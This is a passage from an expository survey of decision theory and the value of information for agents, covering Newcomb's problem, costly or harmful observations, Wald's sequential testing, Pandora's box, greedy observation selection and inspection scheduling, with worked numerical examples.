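Another rival, evidential decision theory, fails for a different reason. It judges an action by the outcomes the action is evidence for, even those it doesn't cause. In Newcomb's problem, the classic test, an agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that it would take both. An evidential agent expects $990,000 from taking the closed box alone and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes only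 the closed box.

If the agent can first look inside the closed box for free, it will then take both boxes whatever it sees, because that earns $1,000 more. Looking therefore means taking both boxes, and the evidential agent would pay a great deal to avoid it. Pettigrew describes a theorem by Michael Nielsen that identifies which theories of this general type always value free information. They are all forms of causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. Anyone who is sure that free information is worth having can treat this as an argument for causal decision theory.

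### Not knowing what one has learned

An agent that maximises expected utility with precise probabilities can still lose by observing if it can't tell exactly what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow adapt an example by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

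Two of those three numbers are even, so the agent becomes two-thirds confident that the position is even, which is wrong. At every position on the dial, looking makes the agent two-thirds confident in the wrong answer. The agent can bet on even or on odd, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. It buys neither bet without looking, but after looking it always buys the losing one.

The agent could avoid this if it knew what its evidence was. Only position 53 produces the evidence "52, 53 or 54", so an agent that recognised this evidence could work out that the hand was at 53. The example assumes that the agent can't distinguish this evidence from the evidence it would have if the hand were one place further along.

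One could object that people can always tell what their evidence is, but Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious when perception is blurry, and that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on it. One could also object that the agent would put most of its confidence in the middle position. Ahmed and Salow accept that a glance would be useful if the agent were, say, 80% sure of 53. But the problem still arises, at a suitable price for the bets, whenever each neighbouring position gets more than 25%.

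Whether to look at such a clock depends on the decision. In a variant Pettigrew describes, the bets are about which half of the dial the hand is in, and a glance always leads to the right bet. Pettigrew also explains a result by the economist John Geanakoplos. Even if the possible pieces of evidence overlap, looking is safe for every decision if three conditions hold. The evidence must be true, one of any two overlapping pieces of evidence must include the other, and in every state the evidence leaves open, the agent must learn at least as much as it actually did. The clock satisfies only the first condition.

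Miriam Schoenfield's solution, which Pettigrew also covers, is to update on having received the evidence instead of on its content. Philosophers disagree about whether someone glancing at a clock can do this. An agent that reads a sensor's display or a witness's statement usually can, and doing so can make a large difference.

Pettigrew's example of a fraud investigation shows how. The chief executive, the finance chief and the operations chief are equally likely to be guilty. The chief executive's loyal assistant knows who did it. He will name the finance chief or the operations chief if either is guilty, but if the chief executive is guilty, he will say only that it was one of the other two. Suppose the investigator gains 1 for clearing an innocent chief executive, loses 3 for clearing a guilty one, and gets 0 for doing nothing. Without interviewing the assistant, the investigator does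 nothing, because clearing the chief executive has an expected value of −1/3.

If the investigator takes the assistant's words at face value, every possible answer leads the investigator to clear the chief executive, so the interview has a value of −1/3. If the investigator instead considers when the assistant would give a vague answer, the investigator can infer from such an answer that the chief executive is guilty. The investigator then clears the chief executive only when the assistant names someone, and the interview is worth 2/3. An agent that reads web pages or other people's reports faces the same choice between believing what a source says and reasoning about why it says it.

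Ahmed and Salow propose a principle that still holds in the clock case and for agents with Allais preferences. A rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. Ignoring the answer counts as one way of depending on it, so the agent only gains options. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer, since it could, for example, program a computer to place a bet that depends on something only the computer can detect. The agent with the World Cup bet could likewise avoid its loss by programming the computer to bet on F whatever the coin showed. A designer who can fix an agent's responses in advance can therefore prevent many of these losses, but not those caused by the act of observing.

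### Observations that change the world

An observation can be worth less than nothing when making it does damage, because ignoring the result doesn't undo the damage. A biopsy can injure the patient, a test drive wears the tyres, and the mood surveys that Gao and colleagues study tire the people who answer them.

Gao and colleagues split the advantage of measuring into two parts. Let V₁(s) be the most the agent can expect from now on if it has measured and found state s. Let V₀(s) be what it could expect if it somehow knew s without having measured, and V₀(b) what it can expect if it hasn't measured and has to act on its belief b. Leaving out a discount factor that multiplies both parts, the advantage of measuring is:

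Σₛ b(s) [V₁(s) − V₀(s)] + [Σₛ b(s) V₀(s) − V₀(b)]

The part after the plus sign is the immediate effect, which is what the agent gains by knowing the state when it chooses its next control action. It is never negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem. The part before the plus sign is the delayed effect. It compares two situations in which the agent has the same knowledge, but in one of them the agent disturbed the world to get that knowledge.

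For example, suppose a user is equally likely to be receptive or unreceptive to an app's suggestion to go for a walk. The suggestion earns 1 if the user is receptive and loses 1 if not, so sending it without knowing the user's mood earns 0 on average. A survey that reveals the user's mood lets the app send the suggestion only when the user is receptive, which raises the average to 0.5. If the survey also makes the user less responsive later, and this lowers later rewards by 0.2, it is still worth sending. If it lowers them by 0.6, the survey is worth −0.1.

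An ordinary fee is the special case in which the delayed effect is −c in every state. The delayed effect can also vary with the state, since another survey may do more harm to a user who is already tired. It could be positive if a survey about exercise reminded people to exercise. The defence that exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning is right about surveys, and this formula shows how to calculate that cost.

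### When to survey: the HeartSteps simulation

Gao and colleagues tested this tradeoff in a simulation based on HeartSteps, a digital programme that encourages physical activity. They used 42 simulated users, each modelled on data from one real participant, and repeated every experiment 50 times. Each day, the app decided whether to ask about the user's commitment to being active, and then whether to send a walking suggestion. The app's reward was that commitment, which it could observe only by asking. Even without asking, it received imperfect signals, such as how often the user was active unprompted.

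The researchers compared an app that always sent the survey, one that never did, and one that learned when to send it. They varied how much the user's commitment affected the benefit of a suggestion, and how much harm a survey did. The table shows which app earned the most at each setting. It gives both effects as average effect sizes, which compare each effect with the random variation in commitment.

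| Harm from a survey | Commitment matters very little (0.026) | Commitment matters somewhat (0.119) | Commitment matters more (0.191) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | Always | Always |
| 0.010 | Never | Selective | Selective |
| 0.039 | Never | Never | Never |

The paper's discussion swaps the names of the two harm levels, so the table follows the order of the columns in its results figure.

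Selective surveying earned the most reward when the harm was small and knowing the user's commitment could change whether a suggestion was a good idea. When surveys were harmless, the selective app came a close second to the always-survey app because it had to learn that they were harmless, which the always-survey app assumed. At the higher level of harm, it fell behind the never-survey app while learning about the harm, but its reward later grew faster. If the effects of surveys had been known from the start, the best selective policy would have done at least as well as either fixed rule, because it could have copied them.

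The user's unprompted activity mattered too. When the researchers made it uninformative, the never-survey app did much worse. An app with good passive data therefore has less reason to survey its users.

The researchers assumed a value for the harm, because the original HeartSteps data contained no surveys of this kind. The simulation shows how the best rule depends on the harm, but not how much harm real surveys do.

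### When planning for the worst case discourages measuring

An agent may also skip a useful and harmless measurement because of the way it plans. A robust planner knows only a range for each transition probability, and it chooses the policy that does best if the true values are the worst ones in those ranges. In their work on robust active measuring, Krale and colleagues show that such a planner can measure less as the ranges get wider.

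Their example has a lucky state and an unlucky one. The agent's first move takes it to the unlucky state with probability p and to the lucky state otherwise. It then chooses between a safe action, which earns 0 in both states, and a risky action, which earns 1 in the lucky state and loses 1 in the unlucky one. For 0.2, it can find out which state it is in before choosing. Ignoring discounting, it has three sensible strategies:

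- Take the risky action blind, which is worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.
- Take the safe action blind, which is worth 0.
- Measure, then take the risky action only in the lucky state, which is worth (1 − p) − 0.2 = 0.8 − p.

Measuring is best if p, the probability of the unlucky state, is between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the planner knows only that p is between 0 and an upper limit, and it plans for the worst case by assuming that p equals the limit. With a limit of 0.5, it measures and expects a payoff of 0.3. With a limit of 0.9, it knows less about p and calculates that measuring has an expected payoff of −0.1, so it takes the safe action without measuring. If p is actually 0.5, it gives up an expected 0.3.

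Because the planner doesn't know p, it assumes it will almost certainly be unlucky. If the limit is 1, it is certain of this, and a measurement seems to give it no new information.

Worst-case planning can also make measurements look more valuable. In another example from Krale and colleagues, each of two states has its own correct action, which earns 0.8 in one state and 1 in the other, while the wrong action earns nothing. If the agent measures, the worst case is always landing in the state worth 0.8. If it doesn't measure, the worst case is an unpredictable mixture of the two states, in which neither action is worth more than 0.44. The planner will therefore give up as much as 0.36 in reward to measure. The effect of pessimism depends on whether the worst case is predictably bad or unpredictable.

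Krale and colleagues consider this pessimism appropriate if the agent faces a real adversary, as in security. It is much less appropriate if the ranges are confidence intervals estimated from limited data, because the agent should then do well across all the plausible values. The planner also leaves out the benefit of using measurements to improve its model. That benefit is likely to be greatest when the ranges are wide.

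The proposed remedy is measurement leniency. The agent still chooses its control actions for the worst case and makes every measurement that the worst-case plan calls for. It also measures whenever doing so would be worthwhile under a less pessimistic model, such as one that uses the midpoint of each range. In the lucky-unlucky example with a limit of 0.9, the midpoint is 0.45 and measuring is worth 0.35, so the lenient agent measures. If p turns out to be 0.9, it loses 0.1 compared with the safe action.

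The lenient agent makes at most one extra measurement per step, each for a fee c, so its worst-case loss is at most c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). With a fee of 0.01 and γ = 0.95, that is 0.2. The proof assumes that, apart from the fee, a measurement never leaves the agent worse off, so the bound doesn't apply to surveys that tire people out.

Krale and colleagues tested leniency on planners that use the act-then-measure heuristic, which picks a control action first and then decides whether to measure. In one test, an agent crossed a winding maze using either cautious moves of one or two steps or risky three-step moves that often failed. All the planners prepared for the same level of uncertainty, but the researchers varied how bad the real probabilities were. When these were close to the worst case, lenient planners that used an average or optimistic model did slightly worse than the strict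 ones. When the real probabilities were milder, the lenient planners did better because their extra measurements let them take advantage of good luck.

In a larger test with a simulated drone and more than 39,000 states, leniency made no significant difference. Krale and colleagues suspect that the worst case there already encouraged frequent measuring, and they leave open whether leniency helps in realistic settings.

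## When should an agent stop checking and commit?

The bookkeeping agent had only one check to consider. Suppose that it can now run several checks, one after another, before it decides whether to pay. The account is right or wrong from the start, and nothing the agent does changes that. After each result, the agent can act on its current belief or pay for another observation. If V(b) is the most it can expect when its belief is b, then:

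V(b) = max { maxₐ Σₛ b(s) U(a, s), maxᵢ [ −cᵢ + Σₒ Pr(o | b, i) V(bᵢₒ) ] }

The first term is the value of acting now. In the second, the agent pays cᵢ for observation i, gets result o, updates its belief to bᵢₒ and faces the same choice again. If the number of observations is limited, the agent can solve the equation by backward induction, working out the best choice at the last step and then moving back one step at a time. But Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991) point out in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of tests. Researchers have therefore looked for problems in which a simpler rule is optimal or close to it.

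### Wald's two thresholds

Suppose an agent has to choose between two answers, and earns 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. It can first buy as many readings as it likes, for a fee c each. Each reading points to the right answer with probability 0.7, and the errors are independent. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the solution in the 1940s for quality control in factories. The agent keeps buying readings while its belief lies between two thresholds, and stops when it reaches either one.

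Two thresholds are enough because V is convex in the belief and never falls below the straight line that gives the value of choosing a particular answer now. At a belief of 0% or 100%, another reading can't help, so the agent should stop, and V meets the line for the best answer. As the belief moves away from that end, V may follow the line for a while, but once it rises above the line, convexity keeps it there. Each answer therefore has one range of beliefs, starting at its own end, where the agent should stop and choose it. Between the two ranges, the agent should take another reading.

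The thresholds don't depend on how many readings the agent has already bought, because it can't recover the fees and can always buy more readings. If it could buy only a few more, the thresholds would be closer together.

Heckerman and colleagues describe a convenient way to track evidence using the odds of an answer, which are its probability divided by the other answer's. Each independent reading for an answer multiplies its odds by 0.7/0.3. The logarithms of these ratios, called weights of evidence, add together. Since all the readings here are equally accurate, a reading for one answer cancels a reading for the other. An agent that starts from even odds can therefore count the readings for each answer and stop when one is far enough ahead.

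The fee determines how far ahead is enough. A wider gap between the thresholds means fewer mistakes but more readings:

| Fee per reading | Stop when one answer leads by | Belief at that point | Average number of readings | Expected payoff after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 70% | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 84% | 3.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 93% | 6.4 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 97% | 9.3 | 0.87 |
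| 0.001 | 7 | 99.7% | 17.4 | 0.98 |

With a fee of 0.02, the agent makes a mistake 7.3% of the time and uses 6.4 readings on average. If it had to fix the number of readings in advance, it would need 13 to match that error rate. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average.

If one of the two mistakes is worse than the other, the thresholds lie on either side of the belief at which the agent is indifferent between its actions. Heckerman and colleagues give this belief as C/(C + B), where C is the loss from acting when the agent shouldn't and B is the gain from acting when it should. For the payment, this is 80%, as before.

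### Pandora's box

Wald's agent takes the same kind of reading repeatedly. In other problems, each observation is about a different option. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman described an agent, Pandora, who faces several closed boxes. Each contains a prize, and she knows only the probability of each value it might have. She can open the boxes in any order, paying a fee cᵢ to open box i, and can stop whenever she likes and keep the best prize she has found. A company that pays to test several machines before buying one has the same problem.

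Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value σ, which solves:

E[max(v − σ, 0)] = c

Here v is the value of the prize. If Pandora already had a prize worth σ, the expected improvement from opening the box would equal the fee, so she would be indifferent between opening it and leaving it closed. Under the rule stated in *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015), she opens the boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops when she has found a prize worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed.

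Suppose box A costs 1 to open and is equally likely to contain 6 or 10. Box B costs 2 and contains 30 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. For box A, the reservation value σ solves 0.5 × (10 − σ) = 1, so σ = 8. For box B, 0.2 × (30 − σ) = 2, so σ = 20. Pandora should open B first, although A has the higher average prize, the higher minimum and the lower fee. If she finds the 30 she stops, and otherwise she opens A, which gives her an expected 9.6 after fees. If she opened A first, she would then open B whatever she found, for an expected 9.4. The reservation value doesn't depend on how bad a bad prize is, because Pandora doesn't have to keep it. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) uses a similar pair of boxes to show how misleading averages can be.

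The same survey describes a short proof that the rule is optimal. The proof replaces each prize with its deferred value, which is the smaller of the prize and its reservation value. No strategy can earn more than the expected maximum of the deferred values. In the example, B's deferred value is 20 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, while A's is 6 or 8 and averages 7. The expected maximum is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 7 = 9.6, which is exactly what Pandora gets by opening B first.

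A box's reservation value depends only on that box, so adding more boxes doesn't change it. This requires the boxes to be independent. If one box gives information about another, the agent has to revise its beliefs about the closed boxes each time it opens one. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) studies an algorithm that does this by recalculating the reservation values after each box. The paper uses a version of the problem where the agent looks for the lowest value instead of the highest.

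### One prize and a discount

The boxes are strongly correlated if exactly one of them contains a prize, because each empty box makes the others more likely to contain it. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tests language models on a puzzle of this kind. The prize is worth 1, and the agent knows how likely each box is to contain it. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by γ, or commit to a box, which ends the game. Unlike Pandora, it can commit to a box without opening it. Similarly, a programmer looking for a bug can test a suspected cause or go straight to the fix.

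If only one box is left, the prize must be in it, so the agent commits and gets 1. With more boxes left, let q be the probability of the most likely one. Committing to it is worth q. Checking it is worth:

γ × [q + (1 − q) × V(the other boxes)]

The agent picks whichever is larger. Ding and colleagues show in an appendix that the agent needs to consider only the most likely box at each step, and their Algorithm 1 applies this recursion.

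Suppose the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and γ is 0.5. If the agent checks the first box and finds it empty, the other two are equally likely to hold the prize. Committing to one of them is then worth 0.5. Checking one is also worth 0.5, because it reveals where the prize is but halves the reward. Checking the first box is therefore worth 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.35. Committing to it immediately is worth 0.4, so the agent should commit.

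In their main text, Ding and colleagues give a simpler rule: commit if the highest probability exceeds γ, and otherwise check. Here the agent would check, because 0.4 is less than 0.5, and would lose 0.05 by doing so. The rule is right that an agent with a probability above γ should always commit, because checking can never be worth more than γ. But committing can also be better when the highest probability is below γ, because checking is worth exactly γ only if it is sure to reveal where the prize is, which is true with two boxes left but not with three. With these probabilities, the agent should check first only if γ is above about 0.55.

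| γ | Commit now | Check one box, then commit | Check, with the option of checking again | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.350 | Commit |
| 0.57 | 0.400 | 0.399 | 0.423 | Check |
| 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.560 | 0.704 | Check |

When γ is 0.57, the first check is worth making only because the agent may check again before it commits. An agent that assumes it must commit after one check will skip that check.

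### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

Under the myopic rule, an agent values each observation as if it were the last. Heckerman and colleagues note that this assumption contradicts what the agent does, because it considers making another observation after each one. Designers of expert systems used the rule anyway because the full calculation was too large.

The rule can fail badly even in Wald's problem. Suppose the agent starts 80% sure of one answer, and readings are still 70% accurate. A reading in favour of that answer raises its belief to 90%, and a reading against it lowers the belief to 63%. The agent would choose the same answer in both cases, so one reading is worth 0, and a myopic agent won't pay for it.

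Two readings against the answer would lower the agent's belief in it to 42%, so the agent would switch. The probability that the answer is wrong and both readings go against it is 0.098, and the probability that it is right and both go against it is 0.072. The option to switch therefore makes the two readings worth 0.098 − 0.072 = 0.026 together, before fees. The agent can stop if the first reading supports its answer, which happens 62% of the time, so it buys 1.38 readings on average. The plan is worthwhile if the fee per reading is below about 0.019.

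Starting from even odds, a myopic agent buys one reading if the fee is below 0.2. It is then 70% sure. The next reading could at worst return it to even odds, which wouldn't give it a reason to switch its choice, so that reading seems worthless and it stops. With a fee of 0.01, its expected payoff is 0.69, while Wald's rule yields 0.87. The myopic agent would refuse a second reading even at a tiny fraction of that fee.

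Heckerman and colleagues propose a partial remedy. If no single test is worth its cost, the agent ranks the tests by value minus cost and works out what the top two would be worth together, then the top three, and so on. If any set is worth its total cost, the agent runs the first test in it and repeats the calculation. A large set has too many combinations of results to list, but the sum of many independent weights of evidence is roughly normally distributed, so the agent can estimate how likely the evidence is to change its decision.

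With a fee of 0.01 per reading, two readings are worth 0.026 by this method and cost 0.02, so the agent that is 80% sure buys the first. But the method includes the fee for every reading in the bundle, even though the agent could stop early. With a fee of 0.018, no bundle is worth its cost, yet the agent would still gain slightly by buying one reading and then a second only if the first is unfavourable.

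How much the myopic rule loses depends on the problem. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which the rule didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of a program that diagnosed congenital heart disease. If single tests are often strong enough to change the diagnosis, the agent rarely needs to consider tests in pairs.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *All Substitution Is Local* that an observation that can't change the decision by itself never lowers the expected value of a later one, and may raise it. For example, the first 70% reading is worth nothing alone, but after it, the second reading could change the decision.

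Shah and colleagues' example has three possible states, a safe action, and one risky action suited to each of the first two states. The agent thinks the third state is most likely and would take the safe action. Observation i helps it recognise the first state but is too weak to change its choice, so it is worth 0. Observation j helps it recognise the second state and is worth 0.068. If the agent makes observation i first, the value of j rises to 0.085 on average, because i often makes the first state less likely and leaves the agent to decide between the second and third, which j helps with. If the agent is undecided between the two risky actions, both observations help it choose between them. Each is worth 2.5 alone, but after i the value of j falls to 0.09. This suggests that observations tend to reduce each other's value when they help with the same choice and raise it when they help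 with different choices. Shah and colleagues leave a precise test for this as an open problem.

### Increasing returns to information

A second reading can be worth more than the first, although people usually expect each additional piece of information to be worth less. For the agent that is 80% sure, the first reading adds nothing, the second adds 0.026 and the third adds 0.021. Later gains shrink further, though not steadily. Radner and Stiglitz's result that a small amount of information can be worthless implies more generally that returns can increase at first. If a small amount adds nothing and a larger amount is worth something, returns must increase somewhere in between.

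When information has increasing returns, a small change in the fee can cause a large change in how much an agent should buy. Suppose the agent that is 80% sure has to fix the number of readings in advance. It should buy none at a fee of 0.017, but five at 0.016. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) lists such jumps in demand among the consequences of increasing returns, and adds that agents won't buy small quantities of information and will tend to specialise in producing it.

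Chade and Schlee also examine the conditions behind the result. Starting from no information, a slight increase must change the probabilities of the possible signals smoothly, and it must change the agent's best action only slightly or not at all. Both conditions can fail:

- An agent that is exactly indifferent between two actions can benefit from the slightest hint, since any hint breaks the tie.
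- A signal that rarely appears but settles the question when it does is valuable from the start, because even a small chance of seeing it can change the decision completely.

Some economic models avoid the problem by measuring information as a number of normally distributed readings. If that number can vary continuously, even the first small fraction of a reading is quite informative, and its value isn't zero. But Chade and Schlee construct a decision, with no upper limit on payoffs, in which each extra reading is worth more than the last. They cite a theorem by Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith that, with finitely many states and actions, the value of an extra reading eventually falls.

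Whitmeyer's reply also covers larger amounts of information, and its answer depends on how the amount is measured. If size means how far an observation is expected to move the agent's belief, and the agent can choose the most useful observation of each size, returns never increase. The proof relies on the agent being able to mix observations at random. For example, an agent limited to an average of one reading per decision can toss a coin to take two readings half the time and none otherwise. A single reading is worth 0 to the agent that is 80% sure, but this mixture is worth 0.013. If the agent instead gets the least useful observation of each size, small amounts are worthless at almost every starting belief.

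Chade and Schlee show that relabelling the units can't remove the difficulty when the available observations are fixed. This is consistent with Whitmeyer, who changes which observations are available. An agent that can design its own tests is closer to Whitmeyer's favourable case. An agent with one mediocre sensor has to take several readings or none, unless it can average its use of the sensor over many decisions.

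### When greedy selection works

An agent often has many possible observations and a limited budget. The greedy approach is to pick the one with the largest expected gain, look at the result, and repeat. This takes much less computation than finding the best plan, and for some objectives it is provably almost as good.

The key property is diminishing returns, or submodularity. An objective f is submodular if adding an item e to a set A improves it at least as much as adding e to any larger set B that contains A:

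f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B)

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends this to agents that see each result before choosing the next item. An objective is adaptive submodular if the expected gain from an item never rises as the agent observes more. If the expected gain is also never negative, the greedy policy achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best policy achieves with the same number of items.

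The proof compares the greedy policy with the best policy when each can pick k items. At any point, adding the best policy's k items would close the gap between the greedy policy's current value and the best policy's value. With diminishing returns, at least one available item must therefore close at least 1/k of that gap on average, and the greedy policy picks the item with the largest expected gain. After k picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. If the greedy policy gets twice as many picks as the best policy, it is guaranteed at least 86% of the best policy's value. If items have different costs, the agent should compare the expected gain per unit of cost.

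Golovin and Krause's main example is a set of sensors that may fail when installed. The agent places one, finds out whether it works, and then places the next to cover as much area as possible. Returns diminish because a working sensor can only reduce the new area that another would cover. Returns also diminish in diagnosis with reliable tests, if the objective is to rule out wrong hypotheses with as much total probability as possible.

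The value of information itself is often not submodular, even when readings are independent given the state, as Krause and Guestrin prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014). This is because the agent may need several observations before it changes its action, which is also why the myopic rule fails.

The loss can be large. Suppose the agent that is 80% sure can make two observations. Each can be either a reading that is 70% accurate or a check that gives the right answer one time in a hundred and otherwise returns nothing. One check is worth 0.002 and one reading is worth 0, so the greedy agent picks the check. If the check returns nothing, the agent picks it again for the same reason. Two checks are worth 0.004, only 15% of the 0.026 that two readings are worth. If the check worked less often, this fraction would be smaller, so the greedy agent isn't guaranteed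 any fixed fraction of the best achievable value.

Golovin and Krause describe more extreme cases, in which certain groups of items together encode the location of a treasure but single items reveal little. They prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximation for such problems in general, so replacing the greedy shortcut with a cleverer one wouldn't solve the difficulty.

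A common way around this is to be greedy about a different objective. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) introduces one called EC², for "equivalence class edge cutting". The agent groups hypotheses that call for the same decision and draws an edge between every two hypotheses in different groups. An observation cuts an edge when it rules out the hypothesis at either end. The agent picks the observation expected to cut the most edges, giving more weight to edges between likely hypotheses. Unlike entropy, EC² gives no credit for telling apart hypotheses that lead to the same action. It does credit partial progress towards a change of action, which the value of information leaves out. The objective is adaptive submodular, and the greedy policy's expected cost is provably competitive with the best policy's.

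That guarantee covers how much testing it takes to identify the right decision. An agent that can tolerate some mistakes may do better to stop sooner, so it still has to weigh the remaining risk against more testing. Golovin and Krause also note that their framework doesn't directly cover problems in which picking an item changes the underlying state, as a control action does in a general POMDP.

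## How should observations be scheduled while the state keeps changing?

An inspection of a machine goes out of date because the machine can break afterwards, so the agent has to decide when to inspect it again. This problem doesn't arise with the invoice, which stays right or wrong however long the agent takes to check it.

For example, an agent might have to run a machine in every period. Between periods, a working machine breaks with probability 0.1 and stays broken until the agent repairs it. Running it earns 1 if it works and loses 4 if it is broken, because customers return the faulty parts. The returns come much later, so the agent can't judge the machine by its earnings. A repair costs 2 and works immediately. An inspection costs 0.3 and shows for certain whether the machine is broken. If the agent inspects, it does so before deciding whether to repair.

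Let p be the probability that the machine is broken. If the agent considers only the current period, its options are worth:

| Option | Value this period | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run blind | 1 − 5p | 0.75 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Repair blind, then run | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Inspect, repair if broken, then run | 0.7 − 2p | 0.6 | −0.3 | −1.1 |

The agent should inspect the machine if p, the probability that it is broken, is between 0.1 and 0.85. Otherwise it should skip the inspection and run the machine if p is lower or repair it if p is higher. If the agent last knew the machine to be working n periods ago and hasn't inspected it since, p is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. After 19 periods p is 0.86, so the agent should repair the machine without inspecting it.

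### Planning past the current period

The one-period calculation counts a skipped repair as money saved because it ignores the next period. If the agent runs a broken machine, the machine will still need the repair in the next period, at a cost of 2. A repaired machine would need another repair then with a probability of only 0.1. Skipping the repair therefore adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the next period's expected repair bill.

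When the agent includes this, the advantage of inspecting over running the machine without inspecting rises from 3p − 0.3 to 4.8p − 0.3. For an agent that maximises its long-run average earnings, the lower threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.0625. The upper threshold stays at 0.85, because inspecting and repairing without inspecting both leave the machine working and differ only in their immediate cost.

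The next table gives the average earnings per period for three inspection schedules, and the schedule that results from using the one-period rule.

| Inspection fee | Every period | Every second period | Every third period | One-period rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.24 | Indifferent between the first two |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 | Every second period |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.14 | Every third period |

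With a fee of 0.6, an agent that follows the one-period rule loses almost half of what it could earn. But even an agent that plans ahead should sometimes wait to inspect. At this fee, the best schedule is to inspect every other period, because an agent that can inspect next period risks only one bad period by waiting.

### Inspection in operations research

The agent leaves the machine working after every inspection, so the problem restarts each time and the agent has to find only one number, the interval between inspections. *A Note on Quality Control under Markovian Deterioration* (1980) uses the same idea to turn a quality control problem with two states and two actions into a renewal problem, meaning one that keeps restarting. That problem can then be solved by searching over a single number instead of by backward induction.

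Operations researchers studied such schedules long before AI researchers did. *Inspection—Maintenance—Replacement Schedules Under Markovian Deterioration* (1962) shows that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the schedule with the lowest average cost. Ross (1971), in *Quality Control under Markovian Deterioration*, studied a production process whose hidden state determines the quality of what it makes. The agent learns the state only by sampling an item, and it pays for inspecting, producing and revising the process. In the technical report behind the article, Ross lets the inspection cost depend on the process's state.

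Equipment often wears out gradually instead of either working or not. Mine and Kawai (1982), in *An Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Policy of a Deteriorating System*, prove that the best interval between inspections then shortens as the system degrades. The two-state machine shows why. With a fee of 0.6, the agent should inspect every second period if the risk of a breakdown is 0.1, but every period if it is 0.3.

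Hansen and Cohen's 1993 paper *Learning Monitoring Strategies to Compensate for Model Uncertainty* added monitoring costs to Markov decision problems for AI agents whose actions have uncertain results. Winkelmann's *Markov Control with Rare State Observation* studies processes that can change at any moment, where each observation has a fixed cost.

Researchers in these fields have not always noticed each other's work. *Cost of Sensing in Optimal Control* (2026) adds a sensing cost to the usual costs of control effort and of straying from the target. It claims that nobody had reported including sensing costs in optimal control before, although Ross and Winkelmann had both done something very similar.

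### The Bellman equation with a paid measurement

The machine needs only one number, but most problems need a full policy. The standard tool is the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a belief now in terms of the values of the beliefs that may follow. Let V(b) be the most the agent can expect from belief b onwards, and let r(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) be the expected reward for taking action a. Let bₐ be the predicted belief after a, before any measurement. Under the joint convention, the agent compares:

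- without a measurement: Q(b, ⟨a, 0⟩) = r(b, a) + γ V(bₐ)
- with a measurement: Q(b, ⟨a, 1⟩) = r(b, a) − c + γ Σₛ′ bₐ(s′) V(s′)

V(b) is the largest of these values over all control actions and both measurement choices. V(s′) is the value of being certain that the state is s′.

If we subtract the first line from the second, we get the measuring value of action a:

−c + γ [Σₛ′ bₐ(s′) V(s′) − V(bₐ)]

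The term in brackets has the same form as the value of perfect information in a single decision, except that V replaces the payoffs of one choice and so includes every later action and measurement. Since V is convex in the belief, the term is never negative.

Measurements can fail. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, each action a reveals the next state with its own probability β. The agent's discounted future value is then a weighted average over whether the state is revealed, γ [β Σₛ′ bₐ(s′) V(s′) + (1 − β) V(bₐ)]. The paper proves that this version of the equation has exactly one solution and that an optimal policy exists. Applying the equation to any two candidate solutions shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated application brings every starting guess to the same answer.

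### What the agent has to remember

A belief can take infinitely many values, so an agent can't store V for all of them. If measurements are exact, it can index V by the last observed state and the actions taken since then, because each measurement makes everything before it irrelevant.

The agent gets no new information between measurements, so it can plan the whole interval in advance. Each time it measures the state, it chooses when to measure next and the sequence of actions to take until then.

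For example, suppose there are 10 states and 4 actions, and the agent last saw the state ten steps ago. It can then be in 10 × 4¹⁰ different situations, or about 10 million. If it had instead received one of ten possible noisy signals at every step, there would be 40¹⁰ possible histories, or about 10 quadrillion.

The observation cost model of Reisinger and Tam shrinks the problem much further. An agent in that model must repeat its last action until it pays to look again, so it needs to remember only the last observed state s, the action a and the number of steps n since then. In the example, that leaves 10 × 4 = 40 situations after ten steps. If Pₐⁿ(x | s) is the probability that n repetitions of a lead from s to x, the value of such a situation is:

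v(s, a, n) = max { Σₓ Pₐⁿ(x | s) R(x, a) + γ v(s, a, n + 1), −c + Σₓ Pₐⁿ(x | s) maxₐ′ v(x, a′, 0) }

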